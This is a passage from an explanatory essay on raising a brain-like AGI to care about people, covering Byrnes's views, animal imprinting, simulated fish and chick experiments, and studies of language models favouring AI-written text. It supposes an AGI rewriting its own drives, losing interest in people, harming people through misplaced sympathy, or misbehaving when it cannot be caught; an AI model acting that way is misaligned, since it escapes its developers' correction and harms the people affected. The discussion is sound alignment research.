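Byrnes doesn't generally expect an AGI's childhood to have such a lasting effect. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which summarizes his 2026 revisions, he argues that developers can choose an AGI's childhood but not the world it later lives in. He thinks that if it keeps learning, it will settle into whatever suits its drives and surroundings, much as grown children who move to a distant city often drop their parents' ways. He allows that childhood could matter if the AGI did something irreversible early on, or edited itself to make its childhood desires permanent.

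This doesn't contradict the imprinting sketch, because a gosling can go on learning about everything else after its MOMMY circuit has stopped changing. What matters is whether the particular category it learned stays open to revision. Suppose an AGI learns in childhood to treat people as its company, and each later experience moves that preference a fraction r of the way towards whatever the new experience favours. After n experiences, the share of the preference that still comes from childhood is

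(1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 0.01, less than 1 per cent of the preference remains after 500 experiences. If r drops to 0 at the end of childhood, the whole preference lasts. If r starts at 0.1 and halves after every experience, about 81 per cent remains however long the AGI runs. These numbers are invented, but animals differ in a similar way. Immelmann's male finches still preferred the foster species after years with their own, whereas Kendrick's female sheep and goats lost their preference for mates of the foster species within two years. In male zebra finches, a first courtship can help to fix the preference.

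Developers might be able to choose when an AGI's categories stop changing, but Byrnes sees a danger either way in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). If the AGI keeps updating its categories, new technology will eventually create situations where the training signals no longer match what the developers meant. If it stops updating them, its understanding of the world will still change, until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. He leans towards continued updating because people already live that way.

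A fixed preference preserves mistakes, as with Tex, the whooping crane that displayed to her keepers for years. But a preference that stays open to change can fade, as it apparently did in lambs that grew up with young goats and then spent a few months among sheep. An AGI that spent most of its time with other AIs might similarly lose interest in people.

### How an AGI might recognize people

Byrnes thinks people have innate cues for recognizing their own kind, including faces, ways of walking, the sounds of speech and soft touch. These cues would play a role like that of the chatter call that may help a young cowbird find other cowbirds. They reliably make people care about family members but not about bacteria. The results vary between these extremes. For example, only some people care about the feelings of flies.

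An AGI with similar cues could be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria. It could also care about too many things, and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears instead of people. Byrnes adds that people sometimes avoid sympathizing with someone who is suffering because it feels better not to. So even an AGI that recognized people perfectly at first might learn to stop treating them as people.

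Byrnes suggests building detectors for faces and speech with ordinary machine learning and tuning them to people rather than animals. The AGI would get a reward when it noticed that someone was happy, and another when someone thought well of it. But other AIs can produce convincing human faces and voices, so the detectors could easily respond to those AIs too. Newly hatched chicks have a similar problem, since they are as attracted to a polecat's head as to a hen's.

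Recognizing people also doesn't ensure that an AGI will treat them well. Byrnes expects that an AGI with sympathy alone might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin, because they would feel good. The desire for approval is supposed to prevent this, but it may work in people partly because others could catch them misbehaving, which a very powerful AGI would have little reason to worry about. Byrnes currently thinks that some motives, such as pride in being honest, could persist even in an AGI much more powerful than people, but only if developers create the right conditions.

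### Simulated fish and chicks

There is a little direct evidence that artificial systems can learn social preferences. McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023), in *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, raised eight simulated fish in virtual tanks, in one group of four orange fish and one of four blue. Each fish saw through a camera on its head and learned by trial and error, rewarded only for finding things it couldn't predict. After a million steps, the researchers switched off learning and let each fish choose between an orange group and a blue one.

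The fish spent an average of 85.9 per cent of their time near the familiar colour. Five spent more than 90 per cent there and the other three only 55 to 63 per cent, although all eight had the same learning rules. McGraw and colleagues suggest that curiosity produced the preference because other fish were the least predictable things in the tank.

The researchers extended this work in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (2024) and got similar results with four forms of curiosity. Fish raised alone showed little or no preference, and a much weaker curiosity reward also weakened the preference. Most of the simulated fish spent almost all their time with the familiar group, while the real zebrafish they were modelled on spent about 62 per cent of their time with it.

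These experiments show that a preference for familiar company can develop without any inborn social drive, which counts somewhat against Byrnes's view that upbringing needs inborn drives to act on. But swimming near a group is very different from caring about it. Every simulated fish also grew up with fish of its own colour, so none was cross-fostered. The real zebrafish, however, preferred the colour they had grown up with, whatever their own colour.

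The experiments don't show whether the preference would last, because the researchers froze it by turning learning off. McGraw and colleagues expect that a fish that kept learning would go on looking for surprises and probably never come to prefer its own group. One could test this by moving an orange-reared fish in with blue fish, leaving learning on and repeating the choice test.

*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) reports that a basic form of imprinting appeared in simulated chicks that learned from rewards for curiosity. But 5 per cent of the simulated chicks learned to recognize an object from new angles, compared with 87 per cent of real chicks.

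### Do language models prefer their own kind?

Language models learn mainly by predicting human writing, so in a loose sense people have already raised them. Byrnes considers them a very different kind of system from the AGI he has in mind, but researchers can still use them to test whether an AI formed by human culture favours people.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave five language models two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The models had to recommend one, and saw each pair in both orders. A few people did the same task without knowing who had written each description. The table shows how often each group chose the AI-written description.

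| Item | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

If AI-written descriptions were simply better, people should have preferred them about as often as the models did. For products, the difference between people and models is too large to dismiss easily. But only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item, and newer models have long since replaced the five in the experiment.

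A preference for AI-written text doesn't mean that a model recognizes its own kind. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to see whether each model had an extra preference for its own writing. After allowing for how much all the models liked each writer, this preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a difference of five points, but could easily have missed one of three.

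The models may favour text because its style is familiar. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which models scored text higher when it was predictable to them, whoever had written it. Familiarity could also explain how Viki the chimpanzee sorted her own photograph. The reanalysis can't rule out that models recognize AI writing in general and favour it for that reason, but familiarity is a simpler explanation.

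Language models also pick up human attitudes to groups. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models that had no further training in how to respond favoured the group called "we" and disparaged others, as people often do. They were probably imitating human writing, so the result doesn't show that the models see themselves as members of any group. It does suggest that an AI brought up on human culture can learn people's hostility to outsiders.

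### Where the analogy fails

Wolves and people are both mammals whose ancestors lived in groups and cared for their young, so a wolf pup is born with drives that a human carer can use. An AGI would share none of this evolutionary history and would have only the drives that its developers gave it or that its training happened to produce. It may therefore be harder to raise than a wolf.

A young animal also needs warmth, food and protection, which an AGI without a body wouldn't need. Byrnes replies to a related objection, that intelligence requires a body, by saying developers could provide a virtual body or a robot. That might be enough for intelligence, but an AGI that could do without its body still wouldn't depend on a carer as a gosling does.

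Developers can copy an AI, so they could give identical AGIs different childhoods and compare the results, which nobody can do with geese. But testing a thousand copies of one grown AGI would provide little more evidence about upbringing than testing one bird a thousand times. The simulated fish turned out quite different from one another despite having the same learning rules, so developers would need to raise many AGIs separately to find out what a given childhood usually does.

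Belyaev and his successors needed many generations of breeding to make foxes tame. Developers could rewrite an AGI's drives from one version to the next, and an AGI might learn to rewrite its own. A single edit might then remove even a preference that no later experience could change.
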